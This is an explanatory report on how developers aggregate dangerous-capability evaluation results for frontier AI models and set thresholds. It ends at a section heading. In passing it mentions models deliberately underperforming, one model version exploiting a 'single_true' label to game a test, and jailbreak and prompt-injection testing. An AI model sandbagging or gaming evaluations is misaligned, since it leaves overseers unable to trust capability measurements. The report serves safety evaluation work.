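# Aggregation and sampling choices in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models

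## What is combined before a dangerous-capability result meets a threshold?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help a person cause severe harm, such as guiding a novice through work on a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks on its own. Developers and government institutes run these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They can rarely test the harm itself, so they use proxy tasks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of checking whether a model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen, since evaluators can't observe the amateur building a bioweapon with the model's help. Other proxy tasks include computer tasks that the model carries out with tools and trials in which people attempt something difficult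 with access to the model.

The results are then compared with a capability threshold, which the same paper defines as a level of ability at which access to the model would significantly enhance someone's power to cause severe harm, relative to existing tools. Below the threshold, a developer can defend a release by arguing that the model cannot do the dangerous thing and so needs no special protection (an inability argument). Above the threshold, that argument fails and the developer has to add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, or guarding its files against theft. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers' safety frameworks list the safeguards that a given capability requires, while others call for a second assessment of the overall risk once safeguards are in place.

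A threshold typically describes what a model can help someone do, while a test produces hundreds or thousands of separate outcomes. An aggregation rule turns those outcomes into a number or a verdict, and the choice between two reasonable rules can determine whether a model meets the threshold.

### The layers

The smallest unit is the attempt, which is one run of the model on one item (a single question, task or prompt). Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can fail an item and then solve it on the next run with nothing changed. An average score doesn't show how much results vary between runs. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a set of language models that scored roughly 83% on average on two groups of reasoning problems. The models were fairly consistent on each word problem about small data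 tables, with more variation between questions, but their results varied more between attempts at the same question when they judged whether logical statements were valid. Letting a model try several times would raise its score more on the logic problems, because a failed attempt there is a weaker sign that the next one will fail.

Evaluators combine results on individual items into a test score. They often word the same item in several ways or try several styles of prompt, and the order in which they combine the results can then affect the score. Suppose prompt A succeeds on 80% of attempts at one task and 10% at another, while prompt B succeeds on 20% and 90%. An evaluator who picks the better prompt for each task and then averages across tasks reports 85%. An evaluator who averages each prompt across both tasks and then picks the better prompt reports 55%. The higher figure fits an attacker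 who tailors the prompt to each task, and the lower one fits an attacker who finds one prompt that works and uses it for every task.

Developers then combine the results of several tests into a judgement about a risk domain, such as cybersecurity. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives an example. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, the best agent solutions reached between 50% and 125% of the score of the best expert-written solutions. On tests related to deception, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 2 of 5 stealth challenges and 2 of 11 challenges on awareness of its own situation. Google concluded that the model had reached none of its "critical capability levels", its name for thresholds. A rule based only on the single best result would have considered just the 125% figure. The report also states that no Gemini model "consistently or completely" enables progress through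 key bottleneck stages. That standard requires reliable success, which is harder to achieve than a single success.

Finally, a model can be tested in several versions. Developers save checkpoints during training, and many keep a helpful-only version, which is trained to comply with requests but doesn't get the usual training to refuse harmful ones. The release version may differ from these. Each version can produce its own score, and one score or some combination of them has to represent the model.

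### The basic rules, on one set of data

One Google DeepMind benchmark is dated, but its results were published in unusual detail. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental 50 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a random string hidden in a target computer system. On each attempt, the model could run 30 shell commands, one at a time. The attempt succeeded if the string appeared anywhere in the commands, their output or the model's own text.

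The model solved 12 of the 50 challenges (24%) at least once, with an average of about 25 attempts at each. It succeeded in 209 of its 1,270 attempts (16%), a figure that matters more to someone who gets only one attempt.

(The paper is not quite consistent on the count. It also gives 11 solved challenges, and its table of successes fits that number: nine challenges with a success rate, plus two trivial "strawman" tasks that only check whether the model can follow simple orders.)

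The nine listed rates allow a comparison of the common rules. They range from 5%, for searching a large file system while evading a detection method hidden from the model, to 66%, for exploiting a flaw in a web server package. Excluding the strawman tasks, which have no rates in the table, there are 48 challenges, 39 of which have no recorded success. In the formulas below, n is the number of items and pᵢ is the chance that one attempt on item i succeeds. The results assume that the observed rates are the true rates and that attempts are independent.

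| Rule | Formula | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, or single-attempt success rate (pass@1) | (1/n) Σ pᵢ | Chance that one attempt succeeds, averaged over items | 5.8% |
| Any-of-k rate (pass@k) | (1/n) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ] | Expected share of items solved at least once in k attempts | 15.3% for k = 10 |
| All-of-k rate | (1/n) Σ (pᵢ)ᵏ | Expected share of items solved in every one of k attempts | 0.04% for k = 10 |
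| Maximum | max pᵢ | Success rate on the model's best item | 66% |
| Quantile at level q | Smallest x such that at least a share q of items has pᵢ ≤ x | Success rate that the top 1 − q of items reach or exceed | 0% for q = 0.5; 40% for q = 0.9 |

The results span three orders of magnitude, although the model is the same in every row. With k = 1, the any-of-k and all-of-k rates both equal the mean. As k grows, the any-of-k rate rises towards the share of items that the model can solve at all, here 9 of 48 (19%), and the all-of-k rate falls towards the share that it never fails, here zero. The 19% may be too low, because an item that the model solves on 2% of attempts would still show no success in 25 attempts about 60% of the time. The model may therefore be able to solve some of the 39 items on which it recorded no success.

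The table's mean of 5.8% is also far below the published 16%, and counting both strawman tasks as always solved raises it only to 9.6% across all 50 challenges. The gap is probably due to weighting. The 16% pools all attempts, so challenges with more attempts count for more, and they cannot all have had the same number because 1,270 attempts do not divide evenly among 50 challenges. If the easier challenges had more attempts, the pooled figure would be higher. An error in one of the published counts would also explain the gap. Either way, "the average success rate" is ambiguous unless the source specifies whether it averages over attempts or challenges.

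Newer results also depend on how attempts are counted. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, found that on tau2-bench, a public benchmark for AI agents, counting success in at least one of four attempts raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 percentage points over the single-attempt rate. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) labelled one cyber result for its model 3.5 Flash Cyber as pass@1, while on another benchmark its CodeMender agent could call the model up to five times for a single final report. The second arrangement differs from an any-of-five rate, which gives credit if any attempt succeeds, because the agent must also identify the successful attempt.

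### Can the model do it, or can a user get it to?

A capability test measures what a model can do, while a safeguard test measures whether a user can get the model to do it despite refusal training, monitoring and other protections. Evaluators often call safeguard testing red teaming because testers play the attacker. The statistics are the same in both (many prompts, repeated attempts, a count of successes and a rule for combining them), but a failed attempt means something different in each.

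A refusal is the outcome the developer wants in a safeguard test, but in a capability test it is closer to missing data, because the model may have known the answer. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends confirming that a low score reflects limited ability, and not a refusal or deliberate underperformance. Google DeepMind's paper recommends running capability tests on models without safeguards that suppress their abilities, on the grounds that anyone who steals or otherwise obtains a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can remove refusals with a little further training.

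Merging the two kinds of result into one score hides the difference between a capable model that usually refuses and a less capable one that usually complies, which is what a decision-maker most needs to know. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, defines expected harm as EH = (1 − RR) × H, where RR is the share of harmful queries on which the model produces no compliant content and H is the average severity of the answers it does give. A model that refuses 90% of the time but gives answers of severity 8 when it complies has an expected harm of 0.8, and so does a model that refuses 20% of the time and gives answers of severity 1. The first model could give severe answers far more often if its refusals failed, while the second already complies with most queries and has little dangerous capability. *FUSE* therefore reports refusal rate and severity as a pair, with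 a separate entry for knowledge, and keeps expected harm as a secondary figure.

A low harm score on a release version may do little to support the inability argument, because it can be good evidence about the safeguards while giving almost no evidence about whether the model is below a capability threshold.

### Two ways to be wrong

Any rule that ends in a verdict can pass a model that has the dangerous capability (a missed danger) or flag one that lacks it (a false alarm). According to Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, a missed danger can lead to a decision with severe consequences. They add that a false alarm needlessly limits development or deployment, withholds some of the model's benefits, and may cause the evaluation to lose credibility by the time a real risk appears.

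A false alarm is easier to correct than a miss, because a developer can lift an unnecessary safeguard after a week of further tests but cannot recall published model weights or undo an attack. This favours rules that err towards alarm, at least early on, when an alarm only triggers a closer look. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of this kind, under which the developer runs in-depth tests if preliminary ones cannot rule out a hazardous capability. The in-depth tests use fine-tuning and tools to avoid underestimating the model. A false alarm in the preliminary round takes some staff time, whereas a miss there means that the in-depth tests never happen. Some developers also set the pass condition a safety buffer below the threshold so that they have time to prepare, deliberately accepting more false alarms to guard against misses.

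There is no good empirical rate for how often tests miss dangerous capabilities, since a missed capability is by definition one that the test did not find. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) offers a theoretical model instead. In one scenario, the tests lose most of their sensitivity once models pass a certain level of ability, perhaps because evaluators lacked the resources to build new ones. Of the two testing regimes compared, one then has a probability of about 0.1 of missing the crossing of the danger threshold altogether, and the other has a probability of 0.4. These numbers come from the model's assumptions, not from real-world measurements, but they illustrate how a test can perform well for years and then become weak just as AI models become dangerous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states more generally that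 current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

The rule that gives the most alarming result is not always the best one. A rule that flags every model misses no dangerous ones, but its results don't separate them from safe ones. How readily a rule should flag models depends on whether the evaluator is more worried about missing a dangerous capability or raising a false alarm.

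### From the harm to the rule

An estimand is the true quantity that a score is meant to estimate. In the Gemini example, the estimand for the 24% score is roughly the share of these 50 challenges that this model, with these tools and 30 commands per attempt, would solve at least once in some 25 attempts. Few decision-makers care about exactly that share. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The same percentage can estimate either, but the uncertainty is larger for generalized accuracy because the 50 challenges are only a sample of that population. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) adds that a score also depends on the prompting method, the computing budget and the judge, so it can change while the underlying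 system stays the same.

Gekker and colleagues recommend choosing the estimand by starting with the decision the test will inform. Evaluators then identify the threat, the capabilities that would make a critical difference to it, and finally the threshold. The paper's example is a decision-maker who worries about software developers attacking the critical infrastructure where they work. These insiders already know the target, so researching it from outside is not a critical capability. Moving from machine to machine inside the network is, and one possible threshold is doing so with a high probability of escaping standard security software.

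The aggregation rule should also fit the threat. An insider may get only one try, because a failed attempt can set off an alarm, so the single-attempt success rate is the relevant quantity. If the plan needs ten such moves in a row, something like the all-of-k rate, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is closer. An attacker who looks for flaws in a copy of the software at home can run the model hundreds of times and see at once which exploit works. A 1% success rate is then enough, and the relevant quantity is the any-of-k rate, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with k set to the number of attempts the attacker can make. Across different skills, the maximum score makes sense if any one skill is enough to cause the harm. If an attack needs all of them, the weakest skill sets the limit and the maximum will overstate the danger.

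Evaluators have a practical reason to write down their aggregation rule before they see any scores. Gekker and colleagues want experts to settle where the threshold lies while the test is being designed, so that they can later agree on whether a result exceeds it. They can't do this if the threshold has no aggregation rule. If Google DeepMind had defined its threshold only as "20% on the cyber benchmark", the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash would have been above or below it depending on how they were combined.

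## How do developers and regulators combine results today?

Developers seldom use one aggregation rule throughout a safety report. A report can contain averages, any-of-k rates, worst cases and one-off demonstrations, and people then judge whether the results together mean that the model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its flagship model, is a useful example because it gives both the scores and the thresholds for several of its tests.

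OpenAI classifies models under its Preparedness Framework, which has a High and a Critical level for each type of severe risk. In biology, a model at the High level can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. A model at the Critical level can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

### Four biology tests and one verdict

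All four of OpenAI's tests for the High level concern laboratory troubleshooting, because OpenAI suspects that hands-on lab skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI treats as a sign that the model may have reached the level.

| Test | Questions | Raw score | Refusals left out | Refusal-adjusted score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
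| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.78% | 60.2% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab protocols) | 108 | 41.36% | 43.1% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 63.33% | 86.4% | 90.00% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 156 | 48.44% | 57.0% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

OpenAI publishes both a raw score, which counts refusals as wrong answers, and a refusal-adjusted score, which counts them as right. If R is the raw score and A is the adjusted score, the model refused a share A − R of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was R / (1 − (A − R)).

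Astra's raw scores exceed the threshold on two of the four tests, and its adjusted scores exceed it on a third, the tacit-knowledge test. The percentages for that test correspond to 38 correct answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers. Astra needed 48 correct answers to reach 80%, so it crosses the threshold only if it knew the answers to at least 10 of the 16 questions it declined to answer in full.

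Because three results were above threshold, OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra as High as a precaution, but added that laboratory studies with human participants might change this conclusion. It does not say how many of the four tests must exceed their thresholds for a High verdict, so it is unclear whether the two raw scores would have been enough. OpenAI also suspects that the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench are saturated, meaning they no longer separate strong models from stronger ones. It may retire both, which would leave one test above its threshold and one below.

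Most of these thresholds depend on how human experts performed. For three of the tests, OpenAI sets the threshold at the experts' 80th percentile, a score that about a fifth of them exceeded. This is a demanding standard, since the average expert scored only 22.1% on the virology test, where the threshold is 31%. The 80% threshold for tacit knowledge is the score the experts would get as a group if they gave their most common answer to each question. Some of the groups were small, with 19 scientists for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. In a group of 12, the 80th percentile falls between the third- and fourth-highest scores, so replacing one or two experts could move the threshold.

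The model's scores have sampling error too. If the 108 ProtocolQA questions are a random sample of similar questions, the adjusted score of 45.37% has a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 55%. This interval is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data. It includes the 54% threshold, so even the test on which Astra fell short is weak evidence that it lacks the skill. On the tacit-knowledge test, the score of 90% has an interval of about 80% to 95%, and the lower end is right at that test's threshold.

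OpenAI's text gives neither confidence intervals for these scores nor the number of attempts per question. The ProtocolQA score of 41.36% on 108 questions equals about 44.67 questions, which is not a whole number, so either the model had more than one attempt or the graders gave partial credit.

### How to count a refusal

Counting refusals as successes gives a cautious upper bound, because the model can at most have known every answer it withheld. But the score also rises when the model refuses more often, and a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI reports that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of the High tests, and attributes most of the large jumps in score to safety training rather than greater ability. A rise in this score is therefore poor evidence that models are becoming more capable.

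SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra before release, leaves refused questions out when it calculates a score. Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test with this method. This avoids rewarding refusals, but it assumes that the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. That may be wrong if a model tends to refuse the more specialised questions.

For the Critical level, OpenAI avoids much of the problem by also testing a helpful-only version. The four Critical tests ask the model to predict the results of real biological experiments, and Astra missed all four thresholds:

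- On a test of how well variants of a viral shell package their contents, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.
- On the effects of mutations in a human protein, it scored 0.40 against 0.60. The helpful-only version scored 0.35, and OpenAI used the higher figure.
- On cell entry by bat coronaviruses, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 against 0.75, slightly ahead of the ordinary version's 0.42.
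- On the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria, where lower scores are better, the helpful-only version scored 12.58 against 9.40. The ordinary version scored 13.13.

These four scores use different metrics (a rank correlation, explained variance, a composite and prediction error), so an average of them would mean little. OpenAI can still count how many cross their thresholds. None did, so requiring one crossing would give the same verdict as requiring all four. The thresholds are tentative. For three of the tests, OpenAI says a threshold was difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

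### Attacks on safeguards

OpenAI combines results differently when it tests safeguards. For a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training, it reports the share that Astra refused, with 95% confidence intervals. In a harder test, the attacker adapts to the model's replies over several turns. For this test, OpenAI reports the worst case for each attacker budget. If the attacker gets n attempts, the model counts as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. This is the all-of-k rate from the defender's side, and it falls quickly as n grows. A model with an independent 99% chance of resisting each attempt would resist all of 100 attempts only 37% of the time.

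The same document reports an average for indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent will read. In OpenAI's internal test, average resistance per query rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, used an any-of-k rate for the same kind of attack. From 1,810 attacks, it estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts on a scenario would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, roughly a threefold improvement. The internal test used different attacks, which may explain part of the gap between the two results, but the aggregation rule probably explains some of it too. An average can improve a great deal once a model resists the easier attacks, while an any-of-15 rate stays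 high as long as the model still fails occasionally in some scenarios. A reader who saw only the internal average, about one failure in 500 queries, might underestimate how often an attacker with 15 tries would succeed.

### Astra's cyber scores and the Critical verdict

OpenAI pools the results of five attempts at each flaw in ExploitBench, a cyber test containing 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, OpenAI checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. The model gets full credit for a flaw if any attempt achieves the final step. Otherwise, the score is the number of different signs seen across all five attempts, divided by 16. This can give a higher score than counting only the best attempt. If one attempt shows signs 1 to 5 and another shows signs 4 to 8, the pooled score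 is 8 out of 16, although each attempt showed only five signs.

SRE-Bench tests whether models can work out what compiled software does without its source code. Its pass@4 score counts a challenge as solved if a model meets all six objectives in at least one of four attempts. By this measure, Astra solved 99.2% of 262 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. The challenges come from only 19 programs, so they provide less independent evidence than 262 unrelated challenges would.

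A model passes one of ExploitGym's 869 challenges only if it retrieves a secret string from the target and a separate AI judge confirms that it used the intended flaw. Partial progress earns no credit. OpenAI limits how many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) the model can output, and plots the success rate against the number used. The sampling budget is therefore an amount of computation, which could be spent on one long attempt or many short ones.

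The choice of rule also affects how much Astra appears to improve on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, an AI security company, tested both on ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine at least once and GPT-5.6 Sol solved six, which makes Astra look 1.5 times as capable. Their average success rates were 59% and 27%, which makes Astra look more than twice as capable. Much of the improvement was in reliability, which a count of scenarios solved at least once does not measure.

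None of these scores determined the verdict. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, lists two conditions, either of which is enough. One is that the model can find previously unknown flaws and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The other is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Neither condition contains a number, so no benchmark score could show by itself that a model meets it.

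OpenAI also relied on demonstrations. Its experts had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and supervised it without offering ideas or directing the research. After 29 hours, the model had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of its normal protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

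A single success like this is strong evidence that a model can do something, because a working attack on well-protected software is unlikely to be luck. Success on two targets is weaker evidence that the model can do it in "many" systems. Irregular, however, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in Irregular's hardest category. OpenAI based its verdict on the evidence as a whole and does not explain how it weighed Irregular's results against its own demonstrations.

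Developers and regulators have a good reason not to base decisions automatically on a benchmark score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI thinks the model's training data may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to build an attack from the flaw it was given, recalled a different known flaw, and used that one to run its own code. A fixed scoring rule counts this as a complete success. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra still did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol.

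### Google's alert thresholds

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) distinguishes early warnings from final judgments about whether a model has reached a critical capability level. Google sets alert thresholds for these levels. A test result that meets a threshold means the model may reach the level before its next assessment, so a model can trigger an alert without having reached the level. If Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a level, it says so and adds safeguards accordingly.

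Gemini 3 Pro triggered the alert in cybersecurity. Google used an older set of 50 challenges based on the framework of Rodriguez and colleagues and concentrated on the 12 hardest. The model solved 11 of them, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. It used an unintended shortcut in two of the 11. Google's experts judged that it could probably have solved these two in the intended way and counted both as solved.

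A challenge counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each challenge, while the 2.0 models had 10 to 30, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 200. If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts at a challenge, it has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts, a 53% chance in 75 and an 87% chance in 200.

Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro with fewer attempts, but it had more steps per attempt and additional tools, including web search. Google acknowledges that the scores are not strictly comparable because of these differences, and says it cares more about measuring the newest models accurately than about keeping the tests the same.

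The rule fits awkwardly with the stated aim of Google's cyber tests, which is to estimate how much, on average, the model would reduce the cost of an attack. A challenge the model solves once in 75 attempts adds as much to the score as one it solves every time, though it may reduce the cost much less. The difference might not matter to an attacker who can easily check each result, but Google would need the success rates to distinguish the two cases.

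Gemini 3 Pro completed none of a newer set of 13 challenges from end to end. Each challenge simulates a complete attack with several stages, such as researching the target, exploiting a flaw, mapping the network and exploiting another flaw. Google's cybersecurity experts reviewed the results and decided that the model had met the alert threshold but, because of its results on the newer challenges, had not reached the capability level.

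A score of zero out of 13 is less decisive than it seems, because success requires every stage to work. Suppose a model passed each of four stages 20% of the time, independently. It would complete the whole attack on 0.16% of attempts and have only about an 11% chance of at least one success in 75 attempts. A model with useful skill at every stage could easily score zero, and a human attacker could still use it for individual stages. The result supports Google's narrower claim that the model couldn't carry out these attacks from start to finish, although Google described the findings as preliminary.

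Google chose its rule more carefully when it tested whether a model can automate AI research. It used five tasks from RE-Bench and gave the model 32 hours for each, split into 16 two-hour attempts. On four of the tasks, the model has access to its score as it works and could identify its best attempt, so Google used the best of the 16. On the fifth, the score is hidden, so Google used the average. Each rule matches the result a user could obtain.

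Google also calculated confidence intervals for this test by bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing results. It had 24 runs per task, drew many samples of 16 from them and recorded the best score in each. This method has a weakness when estimating a maximum, because no sample can contain a score higher than the best of the 24 runs, and that run appears in about half of all samples. The top of the interval is therefore the best score Google observed, and the interval doesn't account for rarer, higher scores. This weakness may not have mattered much here, since Google found the combined score to be substantially below the alert threshold.

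For biology and chemistry, Google makes what it calls a holistic, expert-led decision rather than using a single score. It asks multiple-choice questions several times, with the answers in a different order each time, and reports the overall share correct. Experts also examine longer answers and try to extract dangerous help from the model. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier models on one group of biology questions, but the experts found that its answers lacked the detail and novelty that an attacker with limited resources would need.

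The alert threshold in this area had also changed. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had triggered the alert. Gemini 3 Pro did not, under a revised framework that Google describes as better calibrated to real-world harm. The revision may well be an improvement, but it means the two models' alert results don't show which is more dangerous.

By October 2026, Google had become less confident in ruling out that its models were approaching its capability thresholds. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's conclusion that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the thresholds for cyberattacks, biological information, and stealth and situational awareness. The last of these is newer and concerns a model's ability to evade human oversight. "Unmitigated" means without safeguards. Google does not say that Argon has reached these thresholds, or even that it is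 definitely close to them. Weak evidence leads to more safeguards under a "cannot rule out" standard.

### Numerical limits and regulation

Some developers have written numerical limits into their rules. The August 2025 version of xAI's *Risk Management Framework* required the company's models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. This limits behaviour, not capability, so a highly capable model could meet it by refusing to answer.

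Such an average can also hide a serious weakness in one area. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists 12 categories of harmful request in its refusal test, including drug offences, hacking and weapons of mass destruction. If a test had the same number of queries in each category, a model that answered 60% of the queries about weapons of mass destruction and refused all the others would have an overall answer rate of only 5%. A separate limit on the answer rate in each category would catch this.

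Regulators have asked for careful testing without choosing an aggregation rule. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, and its Safety and Security chapter applies to developers of the most capable models. Signatories agree to set criteria for acceptable risk, normally as measurable levels of capability, with a safety margin for uncertainties such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability. They also agree to make their evaluations scientifically valid and reproducible. The Code does not specify the number of attempts or whether developers should compare the average or the worst case with their threshold.

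NIST's statistical advice is voluntary too. It distinguishes accuracy on a fixed test from accuracy on similar questions. This distinction matters for results such as Astra's ProtocolQA score, where the uncertainty interval for accuracy on similar questions includes the threshold. A developer who follows the advice in full still has to decide whether to compare the threshold with the score or with the upper end of the interval.

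The table compares the main rules. "Not given" means that the text accompanying the result does not state the figure.

| Test or policy | Rule | Attempts | Uncertainty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High biology | Refusal-adjusted scores against four thresholds; three exceeded | Not given | Not given | OpenAI, with room to revise after lab studies |
| OpenAI, Critical biology | Four thresholds, with the better of two model versions where OpenAI tested both; none crossed | Not given | Not given | OpenAI |
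| OpenAI, Critical cyber | Pooled credit, pass@1, pass@4 and expert demonstrations | 5 on ExploitBench, up to 4 on SRE-Bench | Not given | OpenAI, on all the evidence |
| OpenAI, multi-turn jailbreaks | Model must resist every attempt | Varies with attacker's budget | Not given | No threshold given |
| Google, hard cyber challenges | Solved at least once | 75 for Gemini 3 Pro | Not given | Google's cybersecurity experts |
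| Google, AI research | Best of 16, or the average where scores are hidden | 24 runs, resampled | 95% intervals | Google |
| xAI, August 2025 framework | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries answered | Not given | Not given | xAI |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer's own criteria plus a safety margin | No fixed number | Margin must allow for uncertainty | Developer, under EU supervision |

### Verdicts that the results do not explain

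Companies acknowledge that these decisions are difficult. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that all its member firms have published frameworks covering advanced cyber threats, but that setting thresholds and testing against them can still be challenging. Outside readers often cannot reconstruct the decisions from the published results.

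thezvi makes this complaint about Google's report on Argon, where he often found scores with no way to tell what they meant. He also objects that Google compares Argon with one older model on some measures and a different one on others, so that Argon always comes out ahead. Google's separate, much shorter model card does not reassure him either, because its account of the red-team results is only that they "satisfied required launch thresholds".

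OpenAI's reporting has similar gaps. On a test of finding bugs in 41 of the company's own research experiments, Astra scored 78.05% (32 of 41). OpenAI says this is below its indicative threshold for the High level in AI self-improvement, but the accompanying text does not give the threshold, so a reader cannot tell how far below it the model scored. Google likewise says that Gemini 3 Pro exceeded the cyber alert threshold by solving 11 of 12 challenges, but does not state in the text how many were required. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also triggered that alert, under the earlier version of the framework.

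More detail about methods would only partly help. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers on whether they describe the test environment, elicitation, benchmarks and metrics. A developer can publish all of this and still not explain how it got from the scores to its verdict. That explanation could be short. For Astra's biology tests, it would only need to state how many of the four thresholds a model has to exceed and what happens when the raw and adjusted scores disagree.

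thezvi sees the whole industry moving towards holistic verdicts, in which a developer runs many tests and then decides how the results look overall. He thinks that this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to appear safe. In his view, the decisions of the three major labs have seemed reasonable so far, but none of them will commit to a rule in advance. The case for judgement is real, as Astra's inflated ExploitBench score shows. It would be easier to trust if developers published a default rule and then explained each departure from it, because outsiders could then see whether the exceptions always favoured release.

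Developers have changed their evaluations a good deal in the past year, mostly in what they test and how much they publish. OpenAI is retiring two of its three older tests for the Critical level in biology and has added three that use unpublished experimental data. In one of the retired tests, a label in the test environment contained the phrase "single_true", which some versions of the model used to work out how many correct answers to look for. The test's score would not have revealed this flaw. OpenAI has also dropped two older cyber tests as saturated and adjusted its ExploitBench scoring to match the public leaderboard more closely, which raised scores slightly.

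Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to 217 pages, compared with 25 for the company's report on Gemini 3 Pro. The Argon report's table of contents lists separate sections on elicitation and on whether the model deliberately underperforms, as well as holistic assessments of automated AI research and of the risk of losing control of a model. Google has also added a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which already had critical capability levels. Google DeepMind lists four versions of the framework between May 2024 and April 2026.

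Many of these revisions make the tests better at measuring current models, but they also make successive models harder to compare, because a different verdict may come from a change in the model, the test, the number of attempts or the threshold. Developers could separate these causes by running the previous model under the new rules, as OpenAI did when it gave GPT-5.6 Sol the new biology tests.

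## Should the average or the worst case be compared with the threshold?

Whether to compare the average or the worst case with the threshold depends on the attacker, and above all on the consequences of a failed attempt. The two figures can differ widely. For example, suppose a hypothetical model A succeeds on 5% of its attempts at each of 100 tasks, while model B always succeeds on five of those tasks and never on the other 95.

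| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt success rate | 5% | 5% |
| Any-of-50 rate | 92% | 5% |
| All-of-2 rate | 0.25% | 5% |
| Success rate on the best task | 5% | 100% |

Suppose model A has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 tasks on any attempt, while model B always solves five of them and never solves the rest. Both have an average success rate of 5%, but with 50 attempts per task, A should solve about 92 tasks and B still only five. An attacker who can retry would therefore choose A, while one who gets a single attempt but can pick the task would choose B. "The worst case" is therefore ambiguous as well, because A looks more dangerous if it means the best of many attempts, and B if it means the best of many tasks.

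A and B are the two extremes. If a model's average is m, its any-of-k rate can range from m, when it always succeeds or always fails on each task, to 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ, when every task has the same success rate. An average of 5% could therefore mean an any-of-50 rate anywhere from 5% to 92%. Evaluators can narrow that range only if they record the successes on each task separately.

Real models can be consistent on some tasks and inconsistent on others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research nonprofit METR, describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. If "sometimes" means half the time, its average is 50%, its any-of-10 rate (the share of tasks it solves at least once in 10 runs) is about 67%, and its all-of-10 rate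 (the share it solves every time) is about 33%. A model with an even chance on every task would also average 50%, but its any-of-10 rate would be 99.9% and its all-of-10 rate 0.1%. METR currently runs each task six times, so some of the "never" tasks may be ones the model occasionally solves.

### Which rule fits which attacker

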